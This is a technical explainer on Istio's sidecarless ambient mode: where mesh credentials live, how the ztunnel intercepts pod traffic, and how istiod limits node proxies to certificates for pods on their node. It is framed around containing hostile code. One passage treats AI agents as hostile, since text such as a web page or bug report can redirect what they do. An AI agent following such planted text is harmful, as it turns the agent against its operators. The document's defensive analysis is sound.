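# Sidecarless service meshes: keeping credentials outside the workload's pod, and whether the design suits untrusted agent code

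## What credentials does a service mesh hold, and where does a sidecar keep them?

A service mesh consists of network proxies that carry traffic between the programs in a cluster, and the software that configures those proxies. The programs don't need to be changed to use it. When a program opens a connection, a proxy intercepts and encrypts it, verifies the identity of the program at the other end, applies the operator's rules about which programs may call which others, and logs the connection. Istio, an open-source mesh that dates from 2017, has the usual split between a data plane, made up of the proxies, and a control plane, called istiod, which reconfigures the proxies when the rules or the set of services change.

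A proxy that acts for a program must hold a cryptographic key to prove to the other end of a connection that it may do so. Anyone who copies the key can impersonate the program. Older meshes keep the key in a sidecar, a proxy that runs in the same pod as the program. Newer designs move it out of the pod, typically to a proxy that serves a whole machine.

### One call, from checkout to payments

An online shop might run its software on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers (programs packaged with everything they need) across many machines. Kubernetes schedules containers in pods. A pod is one or more containers that share a network namespace, which is a partition of the Linux kernel with its own interfaces, ports and firewall rules. The shop has a checkout pod, which takes orders, and a payments pod, which charges cards. Each pod runs on a node, a physical or virtual machine,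 and the ordinary containers on a node share one Linux kernel. Containers in the same pod also share an IP address and can reach each other over localhost.

Every pod also runs under a service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to software rather than people. The checkout pod's account is named checkout. If the shop's engineers scale checkout to twenty pods, all twenty will normally share that account, so anything that identifies a pod by its account cannot tell them apart. *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30*, a product announcement from the mesh vendor Solo.io, presents this as a shortcoming of the standard mesh identity now that companies run AI agents alongside their older services.

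Without a mesh, the payments pod can identify a caller by little more than its IP address, and Kubernetes often reassigns old addresses to new pods. Mutual TLS (mTLS) identifies the caller more reliably by requiring both ends of a connection to prove their identity. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server does. Each end presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a public key, and then signs part of the handshake to show that it has the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA) that every proxy in the mesh trusts signs the certificates. In Istio, the CA is usually istiod.

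The name in the certificate follows SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads. Checkout's SPIFFE ID would be `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/checkout`. Here `cluster.local` is the trust domain (all the workloads under one root of trust), `shop` is the Kubernetes namespace (a grouping of resources, unrelated to the network namespace), and `checkout` is the service account. A credential that carries a SPIFFE ID is called an SVID. In Istio, the SVID is a short-lived certificate in X.509, the format that websites also use, as Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?* explains.

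The checkout program opens a plain connection to payments. Checkout's proxy intercepts it and starts an mTLS connection to payments' proxy. It compares the certificate it receives with the identities expected for the payments service. In the older design, according to Istio's *Security Model*, these are the combined identities of all the pods behind that service. Payments' proxy verifies checkout's certificate and confirms that it comes from the same trust domain. Then it decrypts the traffic and passes it to the payments program, which needs no cryptographic code of its own.

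By default, Istio accepts unencrypted as well as encrypted traffic, a setting it calls permissive mode, and it lets in any workload with a valid certificate from the trust domain. An operator who wants only checkout to reach payments has to write an authorization policy that names checkout's identity.

### The sidecar and its key

In the older design, the proxy is a sidecar, a helper container in the same pod as the application. Istio injects a sidecar running the open-source proxy Envoy into each pod that joins the mesh. The checkout pod then has two containers, the shop's own and Istio's, and firewall rules inside the pod's network namespace redirect the application's traffic through Envoy.

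When the pod starts, the sidecar container generates a private key and requests a certificate for it from istiod. The request includes a token that Kubernetes issued for the checkout service account. The token's audience is `istio-ca`, meaning that only Istio's CA should accept it. Istiod checks with the Kubernetes API server whether the token is genuine. If it is, istiod signs a certificate for the checkout identity only. The sidecar keeps the key in memory and uses it on the application's behalf, so the application's own code never touches it.

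This is convenient for developers, but Istio does not consider it a security barrier. A trust boundary encloses components that a defender treats as a unit, assuming that an attacker who compromises one has compromised them all. Istio puts the application and its sidecar inside the same trust boundary.

The checkout application and its Envoy sidecar run in containers with separate files and, by default, separate views of running processes, so an attacker who gets code running in the application cannot simply read Envoy's memory. But the containers share a network namespace, so that code can reach Envoy's administrative interface. Istio warns that a compromised application can tamper with the proxy through this interface "or other surfaces", and that the attacker may obtain the private key, which could be used to impersonate checkout from another machine. It advises treating every compromised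 workload as a compromised proxy, and it considers the reverse case, where the attacker gets in through a bug in the sidecar, "functionally equivalent". In both cases the policies that protect other workloads still hold, because the proxies on the receiving side enforce them.

This is a rule for planning. Istio says that it mainly considers the worst case, in which the attacker can run any code in the component, and it does not claim that every such attacker will extract the key. Extracting the key is easier when containers in the pod share a process namespace or run with extra privileges. *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive* (Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that an application compromise includes takeover of the sidecar and whatever keys it has. The writers work for Google and Solo.io and were introducing the competing design, so they had a reason to put it strongly,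 but Istio's general security documentation, which covers both designs, reaches the same conclusion.

### Three secrets in one pod

The mesh identity key, the private key behind the workload's mesh certificate, is only one of the secrets that the checkout pod is likely to contain. Suppose that checkout also calls an outside tax-calculation service, which bills the shop by API key. The pod then has at least these:

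| Secret | Who accepts it | Where it sits in a sidecar pod | Does the mesh manage it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh identity key | Other proxies in the mesh | The sidecar's memory | Yes. The proxy requests the certificate and istiod signs it |
| Service account token | The Kubernetes API server, or another service that the token names as its audience | A file that Kubernetes mounts into a container | No. Kubernetes issues and renews it; Istio only checks it |
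| API credential | An outside service, such as the tax service or an AI model provider | An environment variable, a file or the application's memory | No. The shop's engineers supply it |

A stolen mesh key is useless at the tax service, which does not trust the shop's CA, and a stolen API key will not get a thief past the payments service's proxy. For an AI agent, the API credentials may well be the most valuable things in the pod, since they can include a token for the company's code host and a model provider's key that a thief could use at the company's expense.

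The service account token causes the most confusion, because a sidecar pod usually contains two of them. Kubernetes by default mounts one into each container for its own API, and what a thief can do with it depends on the account's permissions. The other is the `istio-ca` token, which is mounted for the sidecar and can be used to obtain a mesh certificate. Stealing it is about as useful as stealing the key, and in one respect more useful, since the thief can keep requesting new certificates until the token expires. This is why Istio warns that if a pod can access its token, an attacker who compromises that pod can compromise the whole service account. Moving the proxy out of the pod removes the `istio-ca` token and the key, but the ordinary Kubernetes token stays unless someone disables it.

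### Taking the proxy out of the pod

In September 2022 Istio announced ambient mode, which has no sidecars. Each node runs one proxy, the ztunnel, in its own pod. The ztunnel handles mTLS for all the enrolled pods on that node and keeps their keys. Operators who need rules about application-level traffic, such as which HTTP paths a caller may request, add a waypoint, a separately deployed proxy that reads that traffic. The checkout pod goes back to a single container. Istio's *Introducing Ambient Mesh* gives mostly operational reasons for the change. Installing or upgrading a sidecar means restarting the application. Each sidecar needs enough memory and processor time reserved for its worst case, which leaves a lot of capacity idle across a cluster. Sidecars' HTTP processing also breaks some applications whose HTTP doesn't follow the standard. Security comes up late in the post, after latency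 and resource overhead.

Ambient mode does seem to reduce overhead. Istio puts sidecar latency at 0.63 milliseconds at the 90th percentile and 0.88 at the 99th, compared with 0.16 and 0.20 for ambient mode without a waypoint, and 0.40 and 0.50 with one. *Fast, Secure, and Simple*, Istio's later release announcement, reports that the reduction in overhead can exceed 90% in some uses. All of these figures come from the project itself.

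Jackson and colleagues likewise name simpler operations as the primary goal and describe better security as something the design also provides. They argue that business applications are large and pull in many libraries, which makes them easy targets, so keys are safer elsewhere. They also argue that a proxy belonging to the platform team should get its fixes sooner, because platform teams patch on a schedule while application teams tend to update when a project calls for it. That is plausible, but they offer no data on how quickly either group patches.

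Taken alone, the claim that in ambient mode "an application compromise does not lead to the access of secrets" is too broad. It is true of mesh keys, but the checkout pod still holds the tax service's API key and the Kubernetes token. A few lines earlier, the same source says that a compromised application exposes whatever credentials it has on disk or in memory.

Ambient mode then took 26 months to go from announcement to general availability. Tetrate's *Istio 1.18 Released, Now with Ambient Mode Available* (2023) reported that version 1.18 was the first to support it officially. Istio's *Supported Releases* dates that version to 3 June 2023. Ambient mode was in beta for single clusters in version 1.22, released on 13 May 2024. It became generally available in version 1.24 on 7 November 2024, when Istio marked the ztunnel, the waypoints and their APIs as stable and promised to keep supporting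 sidecars. A beta for multi-cluster meshes followed in 2026. In September 2026 the newest release was 1.31, dated 27 August in the project's release table and 31 August in a support notice (Istio, 2026).

### Code that the operator assumes to be hostile

By then Istio's backers were promoting it for AI agents. *Istio brings future ready service mesh to the AI era* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Istio and Kubernetes, presents Istio as a mesh for "agentic workloads". CNCF's *Istio Enables Global Availability for All Workloads* (2026), published in November, describes a rise in the deployment of AI agents alongside traditional applications. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, which is often to write and run code. A web page or bug report that the model reads can change what it does, so a cautious operator will assume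 from the start that the code in the pod is hostile.

Istio's rule about sidecars looks much worse under that assumption. A compromised checkout pod is an accident that engineers work to keep rare, but when the operator already counts agent code as hostile, the rule means the attacker has the sidecar's key from the start. Moving the credential holder out of the pod looks like the obvious remedy.

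Istio's comparison of its two modes rates the sidecar's security "Strongest", because each workload has its own keys, and ambient mode's only "Strong", because the proxy on a node has the keys of every workload there. The comparison treats access to mesh keys from a compromised application pod as a separate item, on which ambient mode does better. For code that the operator assumes to be hostile, whether moving the credential holder out of the pod improves the security model depends on the relative importance of these two considerations and on how much harm the code can do with a key that it can use but cannot read.

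## How does Istio ambient mode handle a pod's traffic from outside the pod?

A sidecar shares the application's network namespace, so a few firewall rules can put it in the path of every connection. A ztunnel runs in its own pod and network namespace, but it still has to intercept whatever checkout sends and receives. Any traffic that bypasses the ztunnel also bypasses the authorization policies, which is why Istio's *Ztunnel traffic redirection* calls the interception a "security critical task".

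Since a redesign in 2024, the ztunnel in Istio's ambient mode has listened on sockets inside the network namespace of each enrolled pod. The ztunnel process that owns these sockets runs outside the pod and holds the keys in its memory. In early releases, traffic left the pod and the node then diverted it to the ztunnel, which is still a common description of ambient mode.

### Enrolling a pod

An operator enrols pods by putting the label `istio.io/dataplane-mode=ambient` on a Kubernetes namespace or on a single pod. An agent called istio-cni, which runs on every node, then completes the enrolment. CNI stands for Container Network Interface, the standard by which Kubernetes calls a plugin to connect a new pod to the network. Every cluster has a main network plugin, such as Calico, Cilium or the cloud provider's own, and Istio adds a very small plugin that runs after it.

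When a checkout pod starts in a labelled namespace, the sequence is this:

1. The container runtime creates the pod's network namespace and runs the plugins. The main plugin connects the pod to the network. Istio's plugin notifies the istio-cni agent and holds up the pod's start until the agent has set up the redirection.
2. The agent enters the pod's network namespace and writes firewall rules there, which send TCP traffic to ports 15001, 15006 and 15008.
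3. The agent contacts the ztunnel over a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine. It passes along a file descriptor, in effect a handle, for the pod's network namespace.
4. The ztunnel uses the descriptor to open listening sockets on the three ports inside that namespace, and starts a logical proxy for the pod. This is a task within the existing ztunnel process, so checkout gets its own listeners but not its own process.

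The delay in the first step stops the application from sending anything before the rules are in place. If the pod is already running when the operator adds the label, the agent learns of the change from the Kubernetes API server and carries out the remaining steps without restarting the pod. The agent skips any pod that already has a sidecar.

Each port has its own job. HBONE, in the last row, is the encrypted tunnel format that ztunnels use with each other.

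| Port inside the pod | Traffic that arrives there | What the ztunnel does |
|---|---|---|
| 15001 | TCP connections that the application opens | Looks up the destination and encrypts the traffic if the destination is in the mesh |
| 15006 | Incoming TCP connections that do not use HBONE | Checks whether policy allows them, then passes them to the application |
| 15008 | Incoming HBONE connections | Decrypts them, checks the caller's identity and the policies, then passes them to the application |

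The ztunnel's own connections also pass through the pod's namespace, so the redirect rules could send them back to the ztunnel in a loop. To prevent this, the ztunnel marks its packets with the number 1337, and the rules skip packets with that mark.

### Sockets inside the pod, process outside

A Linux socket belongs to the network namespace the calling thread was in when it created the socket, and it stays there if the thread moves. A thread moves by calling `setns` with a descriptor for the target namespace. Linux man-pages' *setns(2)* mentions that another process may have opened the descriptor and sent it over a Unix socket, as istio-cni does. A thread can therefore enter checkout's namespace, create a listening socket and go back, and its process can keep using the socket. Port numbers are separate in each network namespace, as Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)* notes, so one ztunnel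 can listen on port 15001 in fifty pods at once.

To the rest of the network, the pod looks as if it has a sidecar, although it has no extra container. When Istio lists the listening sockets in an enrolled pod, the three ports appear with no process beside them. Code in the checkout container can connect to these ports but can't access the memory of the process behind them. It also can't reach the ztunnel's administrative interface through localhost, as it could with Envoy's, because the ztunnel's interface listens on localhost in the ztunnel's own pod.

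A sidecar has only one workload identity to use, but a ztunnel has the keys of every enrolled pod on the node and chooses one for each connection according to which pod's listener accepted it. Choosing correctly depends on the istio-cni agent matching pods to the right network namespaces. Istio 1.31 fixed a bug that could make the agent pair a pod with the wrong namespace if a third-party process was inside another pod's network namespace during a scan. The ztunnel could then proxy traffic under the wrong identity, which would let one workload pass for another without anyone stealing a key. The agent now checks that the namespace has one of the pod's IP addresses before it enrols the pod.

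### Why Istio gave up redirecting on the node

The first version worked in the node's network namespace, which all traffic between pods was supposed to cross. According to *Traffic in ambient mesh* (Jausovec, 2023), each node had two virtual interfaces, `istioin` and `istioout`, and a tunnel connected each of them to a matching interface in the ztunnel's pod. The node kept a list of enrolled pods' IP addresses. Firewall rules marked packets from those addresses, and a routing rule sent the marked packets through `istioout` to the ztunnel. A packet from checkout therefore left the pod's namespace and crossed the node's in plaintext before reaching the ztunnel.

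But the main network plugin writes its own rules in the same place, and Istio reports two kinds of conflict. The two sets of rules could interfere with each other and disrupt traffic. The cluster could also stop enforcing Kubernetes network policies (the rules about which pods may exchange packets), depending on how the main plugin implemented them. The second is worse, because an operator who installed the mesh for better security could have lost protection the cluster already had. Some plugins didn't route packets through the node's namespace, so ambient mode would have needed a different mechanism for each.

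Istio's developers considered eBPF, a way of loading small programs into the Linux kernel, but there is no standard, safe way to chain eBPF programs from different vendors. They then noticed that sidecars had never had this problem, because a sidecar's redirect rules are inside the pod. Engineers at Solo.io had built in-pod redirection for their own product and began contributing it to Istio in late 2023. It became the default for ambient mode in version 1.21. Istio tested it on the managed Kubernetes services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and with Calico, Cilium and OpenShift. The main plugin still has to get packets to and from the pod, but it isn't involved in what happens to them inside.

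The redesign was motivated by compatibility, but it also improved security because plaintext packets no longer leave the pod's network namespace. Solo.io's *Ambient Mesh* describes this as "guaranteeing end-to-end encryption", which is too strong if the ends are the two applications, because the ztunnel reads the plaintext from its sockets into its own memory outside the pod. An attacker who controls the ztunnel can read it there.

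### From checkout to payments on another node

Suppose checkout runs on node A and payments on node B. The checkout application opens an unencrypted TCP connection to the address of the payments service. The rules in its pod redirect the connection to port 15001, where the ztunnel accepts it and gets the original destination from the kernel.

The ztunnel then looks up that address in its configuration. Istiod sends it a short record for each pod, with the pod's IP address, node and service account, whether it accepts HBONE, and whether it has a waypoint. From these records the ztunnel picks a payments pod and finds that it accepts HBONE. The ztunnel also selects the certificate for checkout's service account, which it has usually requested from istiod in advance. Istio's *Ambient data plane* explains that the ztunnel has one certificate for each service account on the node, so three checkout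 pods on node A would share one. The ztunnel never uses its own identity for connections between workloads.

Next the ztunnel opens an HBONE tunnel. HBONE is short for HTTP-Based Overlay Network Environment, and Istio's *HBONE* describes it as a combination of three open standards. Mutual TLS secures the connection. HTTP/2 lets many application connections share that one encrypted connection. HTTP CONNECT is a request for the proxy at the far end to open a connection to a given address and relay bytes. Only the tunnel itself has to use HTTP. Checkout and payments could use a database protocol inside it, and the ztunnels would carry their bytes unchanged.

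The ztunnel on node A addresses the tunnel to port 15008 of the payments pod, although the ztunnel on node B answers. Istio's *Ztunnel*, the proxy's design document, gives two reasons. First, the sending ztunnel doesn't need to find the other ztunnel's address. Second, the receiving ztunnel has certificates for many pods and uses the connection's destination IP address to choose which one to present. Web servers with many sites make this choice using SNI, a field in the TLS handshake that contains a host name, but the standard doesn't allow IP addresses in that field.

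The encrypted packets leave checkout's namespace and cross the cluster like any other pod-to-pod traffic. In the payments pod, the redirect rules pass them to the listener on port 15008. Each ztunnel then takes part in the TLS handshake for its own pod. The ztunnel on node A requires the identity that this particular payments pod should have, which is a narrower check than the service-wide one a sidecar makes.

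The ztunnel on node B verifies that the caller has a valid mesh certificate. It then reads the CONNECT request and applies the authorization policies, such as the shop's rule that only checkout may reach payments. If the policies allow the connection, the ztunnel opens a plaintext connection to the payments application with checkout's IP address as the source, so the application sees the same address it would see without a mesh. The ztunnel then reports success through the tunnel and copies bytes in both directions until one side closes the connection.

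The ztunnel used the checkout application's certificate only because the connection came from inside the pod. It would have used the same certificate for a connection from any other program in the pod, identifying that program as checkout.

### When both pods are on the same node

If payments also runs on node A, one ztunnel acts for both pods. For a time, it seems to have passed the bytes directly between them. A May 2024 copy of the design document describes a "fast path" that turns such a request directly into an incoming one without sending it over the network.

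*Ambient Mesh* says that traffic between pods on the same node is encrypted and describes the opposite view as a misconception. In its account, the ztunnel handles this traffic just as it does traffic between nodes. It encrypts the traffic inside checkout's namespace, sends it out as HBONE and decrypts it inside payments' namespace. Tigera's *Sidecarless mTLS in Kubernetes* also says that all traffic between pods is encrypted, whether they are on one node or two. Policies apply the same way in both cases.

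The encryption protects the packets from anything that can observe the network between the two pods. It is weaker proof of identity than the handshake between nodes, because a single process holds both private keys and performs both sides of the handshake. If that process is faulty or compromised, there is no second proxy to detect the problem.

### When payments has a waypoint

Suppose the payments service accepts HTTP requests at `/charge` and `/refund`, and the shop wants checkout to use only `/charge`. A ztunnel can't enforce that rule because it never reads the path, so the engineers deploy a waypoint and attach it to the payments service with the label `istio.io/use-waypoint`.

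Checkout's ztunnel finds the waypoint in its configuration and opens the HBONE tunnel to it, again with checkout's certificate. It leaves the service's address as the destination, since the waypoint is better placed to choose a pod. The waypoint decrypts the traffic, reads the HTTP request and checks it against the rule. If the request is allowed, the waypoint picks a payments pod and opens a second HBONE tunnel to it, and the ztunnel on that pod's node delivers the data. The waypoint can be on the same node as either pod or on a third node.

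The second tunnel uses the waypoint's identity, because a waypoint runs under its own service account and doesn't have checkout's key. The ztunnel in front of payments can therefore verify only that the waypoint sent the request, and has to rely on the waypoint for the original caller's identity. The payments application doesn't receive checkout's identity by default. According to Istio, since version 1.30 operators can configure a waypoint to write the caller's SPIFFE ID into an HTTP header, replacing any value the caller put there.

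All this protects payments only if requests go through the waypoint. The design document specifies that the receiving ztunnel rejects HBONE traffic for a pod with a waypoint unless it comes from the waypoint. But Istio notes that a pod outside the mesh has no information about waypoints and connects directly to its destination, and that traffic from sidecars and gateways (the proxies at the edge of a cluster) can also bypass them. In 2026, version 1.31 fixed a case in multi-cluster meshes in which ingress gateways bypassed waypoints, leaving Istio's authorization policies unenforced. An operator who depends on the `/refund` rule would do well to add a policy at the ztunnel that admits only the waypoint's identity. This also blocks plaintext callers, since they have no identity to present.

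### Why ztunnel doesn't read HTTP

A ztunnel works at layer 4, the transport layer, where TCP provides connections between addresses and ports. HTTP is at layer 7, the application layer. A ztunnel's policy can allow checkout to connect to payments on port 8080, but it can't set rules for HTTP methods, paths or headers.

A sample log entry in the README of Istio's *Ztunnel* repository shows the limits. It records the caller's pod, address and SPIFFE ID, the destination service, 67 bytes sent, 490 received and a duration of 13 milliseconds, but not a URL or a response code. An investigator could tell from it that checkout had contacted payments, but not whether checkout had requested a charge or a refund.

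Before it became a specialized program, the ztunnel was a configured copy of Envoy. Sun and Howard (2023) explain in *Introducing Rust-Based Ztunnel for Istio Ambient Service Mesh* why that changed. A sidecar needs about 350 lines of configuration for a single service with one pod. The Envoy-based ztunnel needed far more, and parts of its configuration grew with the square of the size of the mesh. Each connection went through Envoy's chain of processing steps four times. The ztunnel also didn't use Envoy's main strengths, its HTTP features and extensibility.

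The developers built prototypes in Go and Rust, and the Go version missed their targets for speed and memory. They decided against C++, partly because it lacks memory safety, so mistakes in the code can let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. That risk is more serious for a process that holds the private keys of every enrolled pod on a machine.

Keeping workloads' HTTP processing out of the ztunnel has a few advantages. One goal in the design document is to avoid the breakage that sidecars cause with non-standard HTTP, and to support protocols in which the server sends data first. A proxy that only copies bytes does not reject malformed headers. Every node needs a ztunnel, so it has to use few resources, and waypoints limit HTTP processing to the services that need HTTP rules. It is also safer to keep a large HTTP parser and any plugins out of a process that holds so many keys,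 because hostile pods could send the parser any input they liked. A ztunnel does have to parse the HTTP/2 of its own tunnels, which is a much smaller job.

The project has held to this. The README lists "terminating user HTTP traffic" as out of scope twice, for emphasis, and also rules out custom extensions.

The design document calls waypoints, which provide ambient mode's HTTP features, "the real goal" and describes the ztunnel as mainly a way to get traffic to them securely. The ztunnel's other purpose was to let an organization start with encryption everywhere and decide about other features later. Waypoints are normally Envoy proxies, but Istio 1.31 lets operators use agentgateway, a proxy designed for AI agents' traffic, instead.

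### What privileges the ztunnel needs

Linux divides the powers of the root user into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. According to Istio, the ztunnel needs three:

- `SYS_ADMIN` allows a thread to enter another network namespace, among many other things. It is one of the broadest capabilities in Linux and also covers operations such as mounting file systems.
- `NET_ADMIN` covers changes to network configuration, and lets a program put marks on its packets.
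- `NET_RAW` covers raw network access. Like `NET_ADMIN`, it allows a program to send from an address that isn't its own, as the ztunnel does when it connects to payments from checkout's address.

These powers are limited to one node. The ztunnel has no permissions in the Kubernetes API, so it can't use its service account to read secrets or create pods. It can request certificates only for service accounts with pods on its node.

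The istio-cni agent needs the same three capabilities, and Istio warns that clusters that block privileged pods will have to make an exception for it. The agent also installs its plugin on the node's disk. Until version 1.26, the agent had to run in the node's network namespace.

A sidecar proxy, by comparison, runs with no special privileges. By default, a short-lived setup container with `NET_ADMIN` and `NET_RAW` writes the redirect rules in the sidecar's pod. Operators who don't want to allow those privileges in application pods can have istio-cni write the rules instead. Ambient mode never needs extra privileges in the application's pod, but it needs a permanent process on every node with considerably more privileges than any sidecar.

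The `setns` rules also affect how far operators can lock down the pod. Kubernetes can give a pod its own user namespace, so that root inside the container is an ordinary user on the node. A process can enter that pod's network namespace only if it has `SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace that owns the network namespace. These pods didn't work with istio-cni until Istio 1.30, and they still require a node operating system that includes the `nsenter` program. The design also relies on ztunnel and the pod's network namespace sharing a kernel, which is less straightforward when the workload runs in a virtual machine.

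### Traffic that the ztunnel doesn't carry or protect

The redirect rules that Istio publishes for an enrolled pod match only TCP. Other protocols, such as UDP and ICMP (which `ping` uses), go out as they would without a mesh, and HBONE doesn't yet support UDP. DNS mostly runs over UDP, but the ztunnel appears to handle at least some lookups, since its metrics include counts of the DNS requests it receives and of those it forwards to another server.

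Localhost connections between containers in the same pod also bypass the ztunnel, as do health probes, the regular checks Kubernetes uses to find out whether a pod is working. The probes come from the node in plaintext and without a mesh identity, so a strict policy would reject them. Istio-cni gives them a special source address, 169.254.7.127 by default, and the rules in the pod let packets from that address through. This requires a little configuration on the node, despite the claim in Istio's README that the in-pod design needs none. Version 1.31 fixed a bug that could leave a pod off the list for this treatment after a node restart, causing the ztunnel to reject its probes.

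Pods that use the node's network directly (`hostNetwork`) can't join the ambient mesh because they have no network namespace of their own to hold the rules and listeners. Until version 1.31, istio-cni wrongly treated them as eligible.

A ztunnel forwards a connection unchanged when it has no record of the destination address, as when checkout calls the outside tax service. If the application used TLS, the call and its API key stay encrypted all the way to the tax service; otherwise, the ztunnel doesn't add encryption. The ztunnel handles an AI agent's calls to a model provider or a code host the same way, so those calls don't use the mesh identity.

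Istio guarantees that all incoming TCP traffic to an enrolled pod goes to the proxy, but it doesn't guarantee this for outgoing traffic. With sidecars, according to Istio's *Security Best Practices*, this is because the redirect rules are inside the pod, and an application with enough privileges may be able to remove them. Ambient mode now keeps its rules inside the pod too, so a container with `NET_ADMIN` could presumably remove them. Istio does guarantee that a client can't bypass another pod's proxy. To control what leaves a pod, it recommends sending outbound traffic through a separate egress gateway and using a Kubernetes network policy to block every other way out.

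## How does a node proxy get keys for pods it does not belong to?

When a sidecar requests a certificate, istiod signs one only for the service account that the sidecar's token authenticates. The ztunnel runs under its own service account, so under that rule it could get a certificate only for itself. It needs certificates for checkout and every other enrolled service account on its node, but it has none of their tokens.

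If istiod signed whatever a ztunnel requested, each ztunnel could get a certificate in any workload's name, making it as powerful as the certificate authority even without the CA's signing key. A cluster of two hundred nodes would have two hundred such ztunnels, each sharing a kernel with ordinary applications. An attacker who took over any one of them could impersonate the payments service from a node where it had never run.

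Years before ambient mode, around version 1.3, Istio ran a program called the Citadel Agent on each node to fetch certificates for the sidecars there. The agent sent the workload's own Kubernetes token with each request, and the CA took the account name from the token. The token was good evidence that the workload existed, but every pod had to hold one and hand it over. All the pods on a node also shared the agent's Unix socket, and Istio's *Provisioning Identity through SDS* warned that a malicious pod could hijack the socket and steal other pods' credentials. Ambient mode gives application pods no token for the mesh CA, so istiod needs some other evidence.

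### How istiod checks a request

The evidence it uses is the pod's location. When a checkout pod starts on node A, the sequence is this:

1. The ztunnel learns from its configuration that node A now has a pod with the checkout service account. If it has no certificate for that account, it queues a request at low priority. If a connection needs the certificate before then, it sends the request at once.
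2. The ztunnel generates a private key and a certificate signing request (CSR), which contains only the matching public key. The private key stays in the ztunnel's memory.
3. The ztunnel sends the CSR to istiod with its own service account token, and names checkout in a field called `ImpersonatedIdentity`.
4. Istiod verifies the token and checks that the ztunnel's account is on a list of trusted node accounts.
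5. Istiod works out which node this ztunnel runs on and looks for a pod there with the checkout account. If it finds one, it signs the certificate. Otherwise it rejects the request.

The fifth step is possible because the token identifies a pod as well as an account. All the ztunnels in a cluster normally share one service account, so istiod could not identify the calling node from the account name alone. Istio's *security* package (2025) shows that istiod reads the caller's pod name, namespace, unique ID (UID) and service account. Istio's *ca* package (2025), which handles the signing requests, works with pairs of service account and node. It also keeps a separate authorizer for each cluster in a multi-cluster mesh, so a ztunnel can't use a pod in another cluster to justify a request.

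Operators list trusted accounts in `CA_TRUSTED_NODE_ACCOUNTS`. According to Solo.io's *Istiod environment variables*, the setting is empty by default and is meant for node proxies.

A certificate typically lasts 24 hours, and the ztunnel renews it before it expires. Since September 2025, the ztunnel has kept the existing certificate if renewal fails and the certificate is still valid, according to Istio's *The ztunnel component of ambient mesh*. A short istiod outage therefore shouldn't interrupt traffic for service accounts that already have certificates, though a service account new to the node would have to wait for istiod to recover.

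### The kubelet has a similar limit

Istio compares this rule to the one for the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that starts containers on each node. The kubelet needs the secrets of the pods it starts, but if it could read every secret in the cluster, each node would be as sensitive as the control plane.

Kubernetes uses a special authorization mode to limit each kubelet's access by node. Each kubelet has a credential in the group `system:nodes`, with a username that includes its node's name. The API server lets it read secrets and storage volumes only if they relate to pods bound to that node. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* describes a separate limit on writes, an admission plugin called NodeRestriction that the operator has to enable. The plugin lets a kubelet change only its own node's record and the records of the pods on it.

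Both rules check which node each pod is assigned to. A kubelet's username includes its node name, whereas istiod has to derive the ztunnel's node from its pod. The kubelet rule also has a gap that istiod's doesn't, because some clusters give their kubelets credentials that don't name a node, and NodeRestriction doesn't restrict requests from those kubelets.

Other programs that run on every node only recently got a comparable limit. Before Kubernetes 1.35, programs that reported on their own node's condition could by default update the status of any node. Kubernetes warns that an attacker on one node could use this permission to mark other nodes as ready or not ready. Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) lists the remedy, a feature called constrained impersonation, as alpha in version 1.35 and beta in 1.36.

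### Three nodes and five service accounts

Suppose the shop's cluster has three nodes and twelve enrolled pods. Node A runs three checkout pods and one catalog pod. Node B runs one checkout pod and two payments pods. Node C runs one reports pod and four pods for AI agents, which share the account agent-runner. If each ztunnel asked for all five identities, istiod would respond like this:

| Identity requested | Ztunnel on node A | Ztunnel on node B | Ztunnel on node C |
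|---|---|---|---|
| checkout | Granted (3 pods) | Granted (1 pod) | Refused |
| payments | Refused | Granted (2 pods) | Refused |
| catalog | Granted (1 pod) | Refused | Refused |
| reports | Refused | Refused | Granted (1 pod) |
| agent-runner | Refused | Refused | Granted (4 pods) |

Istiod grants six of the fifteen requests. The ztunnels on nodes A and B both get a certificate for checkout, with the same SPIFFE ID but different private keys. An attacker who controls the ztunnel on node C can get certificates for reports and agent-runner, but not for payments.

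The certificates a ztunnel can get change as pods move. If Kubernetes starts a payments pod on node C, the ztunnel there can then get a payments certificate. istiod's check only reflects where pods have been scheduled, so an operator who wants to keep the payments key off the node that runs AI agents has to control where Kubernetes schedules payments pods.

When the catalog pod leaves node A, istiod refuses any further certificate requests for catalog from that ztunnel. But the last certificate it issued can remain valid for most of a day. Istiod makes its check when it signs a certificate, and other proxies don't repeat the check when they accept a connection.

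An application can't use this route. If code in a checkout pod asked istiod for a payments certificate, istiod would reject the request because checkout isn't on the list of trusted node accounts. The code couldn't get a certificate for checkout either, since an ambient pod has no `istio-ca` token by default.

### What the check depends on

Istiod relies on the API server's record of which pods exist, which service accounts they use and where they run. Anyone who can change that record can change the result of istiod's checks. For example, an engineer with permission to create pods in the `shop` namespace could start one under the payments account and pin it to node C. This alone would gain the engineer little, since any pod running under that account already has the payments identity. But an attacker who also controlled node C's ztunnel would gain a copy of the payments key.

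NodeRestriction therefore also matters to the mesh. Without it, an attacker with a stolen kubelet credential can modify the records of pods on other nodes, which istiod consults. The check gives no protection if the attacker controls the API server or istiod. When istiod acts as the CA, it can sign a certificate for any identity.

The list of trusted node accounts also needs protection. Anyone who can run a pod under the ztunnel's service account can presumably request certificates for everything on the node where that pod runs. Permission to create pods in the ztunnel's namespace, usually `istio-system`, is therefore very powerful. A stolen ztunnel token is less powerful because it names one ztunnel pod, so a thief could request only the identities on that pod's node.

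Istiod's check can't detect when a ztunnel picks the wrong certificate from those it legitimately has. The namespace-matching bug that Istio fixed in version 1.31 was of this kind. If the ztunnel on node A mixed up the certificates for checkout and catalog, istiod would still have correctly signed both.

Some organizations replace istiod's CA with another one. Istio requires any CA that works with the ztunnel to make the same check, because otherwise one compromised node could compromise the whole mesh. One replacement is istio-csr, which gets certificates through cert-manager, a widely used certificate tool for Kubernetes. Venafi's *Start using istio-csr to manage certificates in Istio Ambient* explains that istio-csr verifies that the caller is on a list of trusted node accounts, then creates the certificate request as it would for a sidecar. The article doesn't mention a check on where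 the workload runs. The software may well make that check, but an operator should confirm it before using istio-csr or any other external CA.

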